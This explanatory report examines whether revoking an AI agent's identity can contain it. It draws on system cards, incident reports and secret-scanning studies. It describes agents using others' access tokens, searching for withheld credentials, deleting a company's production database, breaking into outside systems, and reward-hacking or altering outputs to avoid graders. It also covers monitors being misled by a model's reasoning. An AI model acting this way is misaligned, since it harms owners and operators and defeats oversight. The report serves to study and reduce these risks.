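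Good conduct would help most where revocation and isolation are weakest, such as with outsiders' keys and access the agent is supposed to have. Leaving a key unused isn't enough, because an agent that copies it into its notes or logs makes it easier for someone else to find.

The developers that favour this approach propose to combine it with other safeguards. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic described secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

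OpenAI published an alignment plan after the Hugging Face intrusion. It is adding material on unauthorised access and destructive actions to pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI is using reward models, which score behaviour, more widely at this stage to discourage unsafe actions. It is also setting thresholds for when staff must respond to misalignment during a training run. It will also test models that it uses only internally, which matters because an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion.

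### Keys that agents used in ordinary work

Some of the best evidence of what agents do with keys they find, when nobody has asked them to attack anything, comes from *system cards*, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases from the company's own trial use. In one, a user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log it in, the model searched an internal system and found a misplaced access token. It used the token despite being aware that it belonged to somebody else.

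In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer where it was running and used it to post a question to a Slack bot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer.

During the same trial, the model used an internal tool in an unsupported way. This required switching on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for anything other than its intended purpose would be fired.

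It is hard to tell how common this was. During internal testing, Anthropic had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code, which turned up "occasional incidents" of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring tokens, but the card doesn't give a rate.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, does give rates. Anthropic found that earlier versions had searched the computer's running programs for credentials. In several cases they obtained keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including keys for messaging services, source control and its own API. Occasionally they did so after the surrounding software had warned them not to work around an obstacle.

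| Behaviour of Mythos Preview, including earlier versions | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction, for example by searching for credentials | Under 0.01% | Completions (single model responses) in monitored internal use |
| Hiding an action the model appeared to recognise as disallowed | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Trying to bypass network restrictions to reach the internet | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
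| Succeeding in doing so | About 0.01% | Training episodes |
| Gaining extra access after being blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |

The top row is the most relevant to found keys, but it covers every kind of workaround, so the rate for credential searches alone must be lower. Anthropic also counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. The company changed the model's training several times with these behaviours in mind, and it considers the final version greatly improved but not completely free of them.

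That is encouraging for people who want to train better conduct, but Anthropic didn't know how risky the earlier versions were when it first let staff use them. A 24-hour round of alignment tests before internal release missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in real work.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during some of these episodes and often found patterns associated with rule-breaking and security risks, even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of either. The model therefore seems to have had some representation of the rule while breaking it. If so, teaching a model which keys are off limits won't be enough, because it also has to act on that knowledge.

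### The PocketOS deletion

Opus 4.6 was also the model behind the PocketOS deletion, two months after Anthropic published the model's system card. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. He says the agent decided on its own to fix the credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, then searched for a token that would let it do so. PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had stopped to ask Crane before searching for the token, using it or sending the delete command.

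PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what drove the action. Anthropic now regrets making a related mistake in its first report on its own incidents, where it drew strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

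In its reply, the agent apologised for guessing and for deleting the volume, but not for taking a token from an unrelated file. Neither rule it cited mentions credentials, so an agent could have followed both and still used the token for something less destructive.

Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Railway's system treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token.

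PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup, but on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, as Tom's Hardware reported. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. Its dashboard already did this, but the programming interface the agent used did not. The delay helps regardless of who holds the token or how well they behave.

By April, Anthropic had changed Claude Code to make Opus 4.6 less eager to take risky steps without permission, after finding that prompting partly fixed the problem in coding work. But PocketOS was using Cursor, another company's product with its own instructions to the model. A correction made only in one product's prompt doesn't help customers who run the same model elsewhere.

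### Experiments with prompts

Prompts can still make a large difference. OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company created a measure of how often a model working on these tasks compromises infrastructure outside the tasks' scope.

OpenAI compared two set-ups. In the baseline, the model received the kind of short, generic system prompt (standing instructions) that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. In the other, it received the production system prompt, which encourages it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and ran in the production *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The production set-up could reduce the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

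That is a very large effect for a change that requires no retraining, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Its description is also slightly unclear, referring to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding product, in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A ratio also doesn't show how many attempts remain. If a model compromised outside systems in 20% of baseline runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave two runs in every thousand.

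The finding also depends on somebody supplying the prompt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without it, because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do with safeguards off.

Anthropic has had mixed results using prompts to stop its models from overreaching. During Mythos Preview's training, instructions to avoid gaining extra access did not always work. Prompting also failed to make Opus 4.6 less overeager when it operated a computer by clicking through windows and menus. It worked better on Mythos Preview in that setting. Anthropic gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete as requested, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. It was supposed to tell the user about the problem rather than write the missing email and forward it. Mythos Preview took such shortcuts less often than earlier models, and prompts that discouraged them reduced the rate further.

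This suggests an easy precaution against agents using keys they find. An operator can tell the agent to stop and report when a login fails instead of looking for another way in. This instruction should work better with newer models than it did with Opus 4.6, but it can't be relied on to work every time.

### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic built simulations to compare how models behave under pressure, basing them on its own incidents and on those other companies had disclosed. One was a capture-the-flag exercise deliberately misconfigured so that a model could solve it only by going outside the stated scope. In this simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts the figure at about 30%.

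The exercise tells the model to break into something, so the percentages don't apply to a coding agent that happens to find a token. But it does test whether the model accepts failure when the only way to finish is off limits, and a coding agent needs that restraint too.

Even the lower figure is high. If three agents each independently had a 30% chance of acting harmfully, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

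In separate experiments, Anthropic took transcripts from the real incidents, edited the evidence given to the model and reran the model from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 had treated a company it could reach as a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent plainly what it may not touch could therefore do a lot to restrain a model like Opus 4.7, but much less to restrain one like Mythos 5.

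The models differ in many ways, so the difference between 80% and 30% doesn't show which change in training produced the improvement. Anthropic has some more direct evidence. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. It measured the reduction on a test it had kept out of training. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the newer models' better behaviour, but it did not find a single root cause of the original problem.

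### Why simulated results may not transfer

In the replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The 30% figure could be too high for real systems, since a model that attacks a fake company may still leave a real one alone. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, so a model that does harm only when it believes its environment is simulated could still harm real systems.

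Simulations can also make a model look better than it is, if it recognises the test and behaves more carefully. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's figures on this. For each transcript from its automated behavioural audits, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

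Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether test awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to predict from a good audit result how a model will behave in real work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, after the replication, so the comparison between 80% and 30% doesn't include it.

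Anthropic's earlier predictions give some reason for caution. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the later tests Mythos 5 was an outlier for recklessness and biased reasoning. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has now added one but expects that other gaps remain. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates alignment risk as low instead of very low, citing the uncertainty that the incidents created.

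Figures from real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they depend on automated monitors, which can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that it was in a simulation, which led them to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Any monitor that a model's reasoning can mislead will undercount misuse of keys, particularly by the models whose reasoning is most biased.

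### Low rates over many runs

A low rate of misconduct can still produce many incidents if an operator runs enough agents. If each completion has probability *p* of including an attempt to get around a restriction, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in *n* completions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.01%, Anthropic's upper limit, the chance is about 10% over 1,000 completions, 63% over 10,000, and above 99.9% over 100,000. Fifty agents that each produce 200 completions a day would reach 10,000 in one day.

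Many of these attempts would fail. Anthropic describes the ones it detected as never subtle and often ineffective. Better training also helps, since cutting the rate of attempts a hundredfold would let an operator run a hundred times as many agents with the same expected number of them.

In practice the attempts aren't independent. Anthropic found them most often when the model lacked the access it needed for its task or when a fault blocked its work. An average over all completions includes many in which the agent had no reason to look for a key, so the rate is probably much higher among agents whose login has just failed.

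OpenAI's figures show a similar concentration. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, without permission, to share information and tools. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

An operator can remove much of an agent's reason to search for other keys by giving it the access its task requires and checking that the task is possible. This conflicts somewhat with limiting the agent's reach, because an agent with too few keys may look for more. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview try to start jobs with looser permissions when its sandbox was too restrictive.

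Average rates are a weak guide to containment for a more basic reason. An operator usually revokes an agent's identity because the agent has already done something wrong. Good behaviour in thousands of other runs then offers little reassurance about this agent, whose training has failed.

### When permission is implied

Training also needs a definition of misuse, which is harder to write than it looks. The simplest rule, forbidding an agent to use any credential its operator hadn't explicitly given it, would get in the way of ordinary work. A developer who asks an agent to run a program's tests normally expects it to use the database password in the settings file without being told to.

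The opposite rule, that an agent may use whatever it can reach, is close to the assumption that led Opus 4.7 to attack a real company. Most people wouldn't accept that rule as an excuse from someone who entered a building without permission because the door was unlocked.

Ownership settles some cases, such as that of the GitHub token, which belonged to another person. The model knew this and could have asked its user to log in. The Slack token is more debatable because the model's own user was already logged in with it, and Anthropic had given the model broad permissions. A reasonable assistant might have used the account to look something up. Posting in public under the user's name goes further, because colleagues would assume that the user had written the message.

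The Railway token belonged to the agent's own operator, and Crane might not have minded if the agent had used it to add a web domain. The agent went wrong by using it for another purpose. It is hard to tell from a token what it is meant for, so an agent that infers what it may do from what a token permits will often conclude that it may do far too much.

A more workable rule might have the agent ask a person before using someone else's key, or before using any key for something outside its task or hard to undo. This would have covered all three cases. Asking too often leads to careless approvals, as it did in Claude Code, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning. Operators can reduce the questions by writing down which credentials the agent may use and what it should do when one fails. In the tests that led to Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified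 which systems were in scope.

Most of this ambiguity arises inside a single organisation, where the operator could have given permission and perhaps meant to. Little of it remains when an agent finds a stranger's key on the public internet, because the operator has no authority to let the agent use it. Developers can therefore train agents to follow a much firmer rule about outsiders' keys, which the operator also can't cancel itself.

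### Training that rewards resourcefulness

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to ignore limits on their access. If a model finds a forbidden shortcut and the grader checks only whether the answer is correct, training makes the model more likely to take it again. OpenAI describes asking an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the hidden library, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

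This sort of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. On 13 May, two months before the intrusion, an agent in training was working on a task unrelated to hacking and couldn't find a protein database file it needed. It tried to get the file with a Hugging Face token that a user of the site had left exposed.

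Anthropic reviewed its own training and found some biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but no increase as training went on. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because the companies measured different behaviours in different models. It suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make every such problem worse.

Developers can't simply train the resourcefulness away, because customers want an agent that tries another approach when the first one fails. OpenAI notes that a good agent should sometimes find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts. Persistence causes a similar problem, because the longer OpenAI let its agents work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

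Both companies are trying to remove the training tasks that teach agents bad habits. OpenAI has always tried to fix faulty tasks, but it runs so many that it struggles to ensure each one has a legitimate solution. Its reward models are meant to compensate for the faulty tasks it misses by scoring how the agent got its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

Training that penalises only the misuse a grader detects can reward an agent for hiding the rest. OpenAI's models have already sometimes erased or altered their outputs to keep automated graders from detecting that they had cheated. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the records its graders and monitors ultimately received. If a future model managed to change those records, training could make it better at concealing its use of other people's keys.

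## How often environments expose usable keys

Revoking an agent's identity works best as containment when agents rarely find working keys. If such keys are common, the operator also has to limit what the agent can reach or rely on it not to use them.

In 2019, Michael Meli and colleagues found credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new ones appearing every day, according to *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026). Later studies have searched web pages, mobile apps, AI apps and the add-ons that agents install. Their totals range from a few hundred keys to nearly 29 million, partly because they count different things.

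### How a scanning study works

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys, using an archive of landing pages from popular sites recorded in September 2025. The archive included everything a browser downloads to display those pages. This mattered because 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that a page runs in the visitor's browser. Developers' tools had often inserted the keys while preparing that code for publication, so a search of the original source code would have missed those keys.

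The next step is pattern matching, which means searching for text in the recognisable formats that many services give their keys. Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that detects more than 800 kinds of secret. They focused on 14 services whose keys could do serious harm, including cloud providers, payment companies and GitHub. The scanner found about 2 million matches for these services' keys.

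Most of the matches were false positives. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens accepts 40-character strings that could equally be tracking IDs or file fingerprints. Rules can filter out some false positives, such as obvious placeholders, but a person has to check others. For *SecretBench* (2023), a dataset for testing scanners, researchers inspected 97,479 flagged strings by hand and judged 15,084 (15%) to be real secrets.

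A real secret may have stopped working, so the last step is to check whether it is still valid. Demir and colleagues had the scanner try each candidate in a request that would not change anything or expose sensitive data. The request to Amazon's cloud service, for example, returned just the identifier of the account the key belonged to.

| Service | Matching strings | Keys that worked | Share that worked |
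|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | 45,046 | 20 | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| AWS (Amazon's cloud) | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| All 14 services | About 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |

GitHub's loose pattern is the main reason so few of the scanner matches in the bottom row worked. Without GitHub and Cloudflare, 1,609 of 7,518 matches worked, or 21%. For services with distinctive key formats, such as Stripe and AWS, the failures were mostly well-formed keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. The share of matches that work therefore depends heavily on which services a study includes.

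Testing whether a stranger's key works can break laws against unauthorised access, even if the researcher means no harm. Some teams send only one harmless request per key, and others skip the test. Testing isn't always possible, because a password or private key may not show which system accepts it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic check. A count of live secrets can therefore leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

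### What the totals count

A study can count the strings that look like secrets, the distinct secrets among them, the ones that are live, and the live ones that allow anything serious. Containment depends mainly on the last count, which researchers report least often.

Counting strings that merely look like secrets can greatly exaggerate how often environments expose usable keys. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 of the most widely used images (ready-made software packages) on Docker Hub, a public library. TruffleHog, a secret scanner, flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of the images. The researchers read a random sample of 1,100 of its 4.9 million detections and found only three plausible live credentials. The rest included package checksums, test files and examples from documentation.

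Their software also marked 2,209 TruffleHog detections as critical, a level reserved for secrets the scanner had verified as live. These affected at most about 4% of the images, assuming each was in a different image. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, reported validated secrets in 8.5% of images, from a much larger and less selective sample. Most were private keys, which a scanner can't test by sending them to a service, so they looked for computers on the internet that used the matching keys to identify themselves, and found 275,269.

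Duplicates also inflate the totals. Demir and colleagues traced 3,752 exposures to a single outside company whose script put the same credential on many websites. Rotating that key would make every copy useless, but until then each copy is another place an agent could find it.

Mobile apps also contain far more apparent secrets than working ones. TechRadar's *Thousands of iOS apps found to expose user data* reports that the news site Cybernews counted more than 815,000 hardcoded secrets (ones written directly into the code) in about 156,000 iPhone apps. That is about five per app, though most were of low sensitivity. David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl tested the credentials they extracted from 10,331 Android and iPhone apps and found 416 that worked, or about one for every 25 apps, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* (2025).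 Cybernews's count per app was about 130 times higher.

Working keys differ greatly in what they allow. The 119 GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues verified gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token covered 3,496 repositories, while at least one covered none. Another key gave full control of several cloud services at a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system. By contrast, one company had published an AWS key on purpose because it could only add data to a single stream.

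Owners sometimes wrongly believe that an exposed key is harmless. The developer of firmware for a radio transmitter that manufacturers worldwide use in drones and toys told Demir and colleagues that an exposed token could only read public repositories, but after checking acknowledged that the token had full access. Crane made a similar mistake about the Railway token at PocketOS.

A key's privileges can also grow after it leaks. Developers had long treated one common type of Google key as a low-risk identifier and left it in their apps. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) describes how these keys can now give access to Gemini, Google's AI model. The security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 such keys across about 250,000 Android apps. A study from a few years earlier could have correctly classed them as harmless at the time.

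### GitGuardian's figures for 2025

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which detected 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project) during 2025. GitGuardian puts public commits that year at about 1.94 billion, so there were roughly 15 new secrets per 1,000 commits. These are secrets its detectors recognised, and many may never have worked or may have stopped working since.

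GitGuardian calls the 34% rise over 2024 the largest it has recorded in a single year. But public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, but the newer report's chart shows about 21 million for the same year. The increase is only about 20% when measured against the earlier figure. GitGuardian may have changed its detectors or how it removes duplicates. Kenney and colleagues call the 2024 count "a vendor measurement, not a census", which is also true of the new one.

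For an agent, the share of repositories that contain a secret is more informative than the total. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it scanned, up from 4.61% of 69.6 million in the previous year's report. The share in companies' internal repositories was 32.2%, which may be the most important number in the report because coding agents often work in internal repositories.

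It is also hard to check. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and it bases its findings about internal incidents on its customers' systems, according to an article it contributed to The Hacker News. Companies that buy such a product may already have had a problem with leaked keys, or they may take security more seriously than most, so the 32.2% could be too high or too low for a typical company. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its March 2026 press release describes products for finding leaked secrets and for managing the identities of software and agents.

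About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, where people share passwords while fixing urgent problems. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the secrets found only in these tools as critical, compared with 43.7% for incidents involving only code. An agent that can search company messages may therefore have access to more serious keys than one that can only read code.

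GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 distinct secrets in public files that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Popular setup guides had included instructions to put keys directly in those files. Such a key is a given credential for the agent the file was written for, and that agent's operator can cancel it, but it is a found credential for every other agent that reads the file on GitHub.

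Code written with help from Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against a baseline of 1.5% for all public commits. The 3.2% figure covers only Claude Code, though people sometimes quote it as the rate for AI-assisted code in general. Both rates appear to be the number of secrets per commit rather than the share of commits with a leak, because the baseline matches GitGuardian's total number of secrets divided by its total number of commits.

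The difference doesn't show that Claude Code causes leaks, because its users may be less experienced or may be starting projects that need more keys. GitGuardian points out that developers decide what to accept and publish, and can ignore the tool's warnings. Whatever the cause, if agent-assisted projects leak keys more often, wider use of coding agents leaves more keys for other agents to find.

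### AI apps and training data

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, which host AI models and let people run them through a browser. It found 3,418 distinct hardcoded tokens in 4,846 apps. RSA private keys were the most common kind, with 662 cases. Hugging Face already used TruffleHog to scan for secrets, so that scanner had missed many of these tokens.

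A single mistake can spread a token across many apps. Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's official account in the container image of an official Replicate app. The same token was also in the images of 76 other apps. The researchers don't report testing whether the tokens they found still worked.

They also looked for apps that print secrets in their logs. On Hugging Face, anyone could read the logs of a public app, so a developer could store a key in the recommended way and still expose it. Their software flagged 936 apps, and they confirmed leaks in 94 (19%) of the 500 they checked by hand. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would leak secrets. Many false alarms came from apps that logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged it only when something went wrong.

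Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, earlier reported about 12,000 live keys and passwords in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Demir and colleagues think the report probably overstates the danger because it doesn't separate private keys from those that services intend to be public. The report may also miss many keys, since the archive keeps only the first response from each site and not the code that the browser loads afterwards.

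The security company Intruder did search that code in December 2025. It found about 42,000 tokens of 334 types across roughly 5 million web applications, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). That is 24 times as many as Demir and colleagues verified, from about half as many sites. Demir's team checked only 14 services and counted only keys that worked, so their figure is best read as a minimum.

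### Mobile apps that need no key at all

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested 444 free iPhone apps with features based on language models. They ran the apps on real phones, recorded the traffic and replayed the requests to see whether the service would respond. They report exploitable credentials in 282 apps (64%).

Only 54 of those apps sent the developer's key for an AI service in readable form. Another 136 sent a token for a server between the app and the AI service, which limits what someone who copies it can do. The remaining 92 had a server that required no credential, so anyone who knew the address and the request format could use the AI service at the developer's expense.

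The three problems affect containment differently. A key that an agent has copied is a found credential, and somebody can revoke it. The 92 open servers have no key to revoke or for a scanner to detect, so even if an operator's scan finds no keys, the agent could still have access to services like these.

### Add-ons that show agents their users' keys

An agent *skill* is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent installs to do a particular kind of job. Skills often run with the same access as the agent, so a carelessly written one can expose whatever keys are on the user's machine. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the about 170,000 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace.

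Chen and colleagues first searched the sample for words and patterns associated with credentials, which left 8,679 skills. They narrowed these to 3,156 by analyzing the text and code more closely. They then ran each skill with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material the skill would read. Three of the researchers judged that 520 of the 1,427 skills that did something suspicious actually leaked credentials (3.1% of the sample). They attributed 437 of these cases to carelessness and considered the other 83 malicious.

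In the study, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exposed credentials while running. This is the study's best-known figure, though it is mistakenly given as the share of leaked credentials that were immediately exploitable. The credentials in the sandbox were fake, so the result shows that these skills would leak a real key if they had one. It doesn't show how many real leaked keys still worked.

"Immediately" is also too strong. The study says the 466 skills leaked during normal execution, but it classifies 237 of the 520 as behaving normally on ordinary tasks, with at most one leak in three runs, and exposing credentials when they met the hostile instruction. Those leaks still matter because agents often read untrusted web pages, but only 283 skills, or 1.7% of the sample, leaked consistently in ordinary use.

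Hardcoded credentials that anyone could read in the package appeared in 107 skills. Far more often, careless developers had left in debugging commands that print a credential, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. Printed text normally appears on the developer's screen and may go no further, but an agent's software captures it and passes it to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed both the user's access token and refresh token.

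An agent can therefore end up with a key without searching for one. This also weakens setups where another program holds a key for the agent, since that program may print the key by accident. Chen and colleagues recommend removing anything that looks like a credential from a skill's output before the model receives it.

The results come from one marketplace, and the more detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, so the rate elsewhere could differ. Agents also expose keys to one another. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings formatted like API keys, posted by 101 agents. Nobody confirmed that any of them worked.

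### The chance that an agent meets a live key

The table below shows the share of places with an exposed secret, calculated from these counts. The Docker row comes from a separate GitGuardian scan of company-run registries (stores of software images) that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet.

| Place | Share with an exposed secret | Did anyone check that the keys worked? |
|---|---|---|
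| Popular websites (Demir and colleagues) | About 0.1% | Yes, for 14 services |
| AI apps on model hubs (Gu and colleagues) | 0.5% | No check reported |
| Agent skills with hardcoded credentials (Chen and colleagues) | 0.6% | No check reported |
| Public GitHub repositories (GitGuardian) | 5.6% | Not for this figure |
| iPhone apps with AI features that send a readable key (Gao and colleagues) | 12% | Yes |
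| Docker images in exposed registries (GitGuardian's article) | 18% | Yes, and 15% of the secrets were valid |
| Customers' internal repositories (GitGuardian) | 32.2% | Not for this figure |

No study has measured how likely a given agent is to come across a live key in its workspace. A workspace may contain several repositories, configuration files, logs, chat messages and the settings of every program on the machine. The agent opens only some of these, and its operator will have given it some of the keys they contain.

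The available data allow only a rough estimate of how many internal repositories contain a live key. GitGuardian found that 12% of the secrets in exposed company-run GitLab repositories were valid. If the same rate held for internal repositories, and each affected repository contained one secret, about 4% of internal repositories would contain a live key (0.322 × 0.12). If each affected repository contained ten secrets, each with an independent 12% chance of being live, the share would be about 23% (0.322 × (1 − 0.88¹⁰)).

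The number of repositories an agent can read matters just as much. If each repository had a 4% chance of containing a live key, an agent with access to 50 would have an 87% chance of reaching at least one. The actual chance is probably lower, because careless teams tend to leave keys in several of their repositories and the same key often appears more than once. Still, an agent that can search a whole company's code can have a high chance of reaching a live key even when the rate per repository is low.

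The closest thing to a measurement of whole workspaces comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials from infected machines. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, or nearly five per machine. On average, each live secret appeared in eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would usually leave other copies.

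Secrets were spread unevenly across the machines. About 56% held ten or fewer, while 405 machines held more than 100. GitGuardian doesn't break down the lowest group, so some of those machines may have held none. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only machines the attack reached, and 59% of those were servers that build and test software automatically. But coding agents often run on this kind of machine. An agent with full access to a working developer's computer can probably find several keys that nobody meant it to use.

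An agent that can search the internet almost certainly has some live key available to it, since Demir and colleagues found 1,748 on landing pages alone. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can find a key that helps with its task, like the stranger's Hugging Face token that OpenAI's agent tried in May. Even a key that appears on one page in a million is easy to reach if a search engine or code search can locate it.

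Revocation alone is therefore most likely to contain an agent that runs in a fresh container with one clean repository and no internet access, and least likely to contain one that runs under a developer's own account or can search a company's messages. Many agents fall in between, and their operators currently have to guess whether revocation would be enough.

Operators could measure how often environments expose usable keys by scanning each workspace before the agent starts. They can lawfully test their own keys and can ask other owners for permission to test the rest. They would then exclude the credentials they issued to the agent and record what the remaining live ones allow. After the run, they would scan the agent's transcript to separate keys the model saw from keys in files the agent never opened.

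AI developers that already monitor their agents could do this across thousands of sessions and publish the rates without revealing any keys. They would need to include sessions in which the agent found no keys, which incident reports leave out. They should also report separate rates for sessions in which a login failed, because that is when agents have the most reason to look for another key.

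## What capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges show

A live key gives an agent extra access only if the agent can find it and work out what it opens. The scanning studies don't measure that, because researchers did the searching themselves with purpose-built tools. Security tests come closer, since they measure how far an agent gets when instructed to break into a system.

In AISI's cyber ranges, experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain that an agent with existing network access must work through. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

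The designer of a capture-the-flag chain has to leave something for the solver to find, such as a password on one machine that opens the next. An agent that gets through can evidently search a machine, recognise a password and try it in the right place. But its success is not evidence of how many real machines contain such a password, because the designer planted this one.

AISI's earlier ranges also had no active defenders to notice a stolen password and cancel it, and an agent was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Scores on these ranges therefore reflect how far an agent can get with found credentials when nobody revokes anything.

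### Zero Energy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. According to AISI, a newer version of the model then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Two later OpenAI models have since solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

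*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

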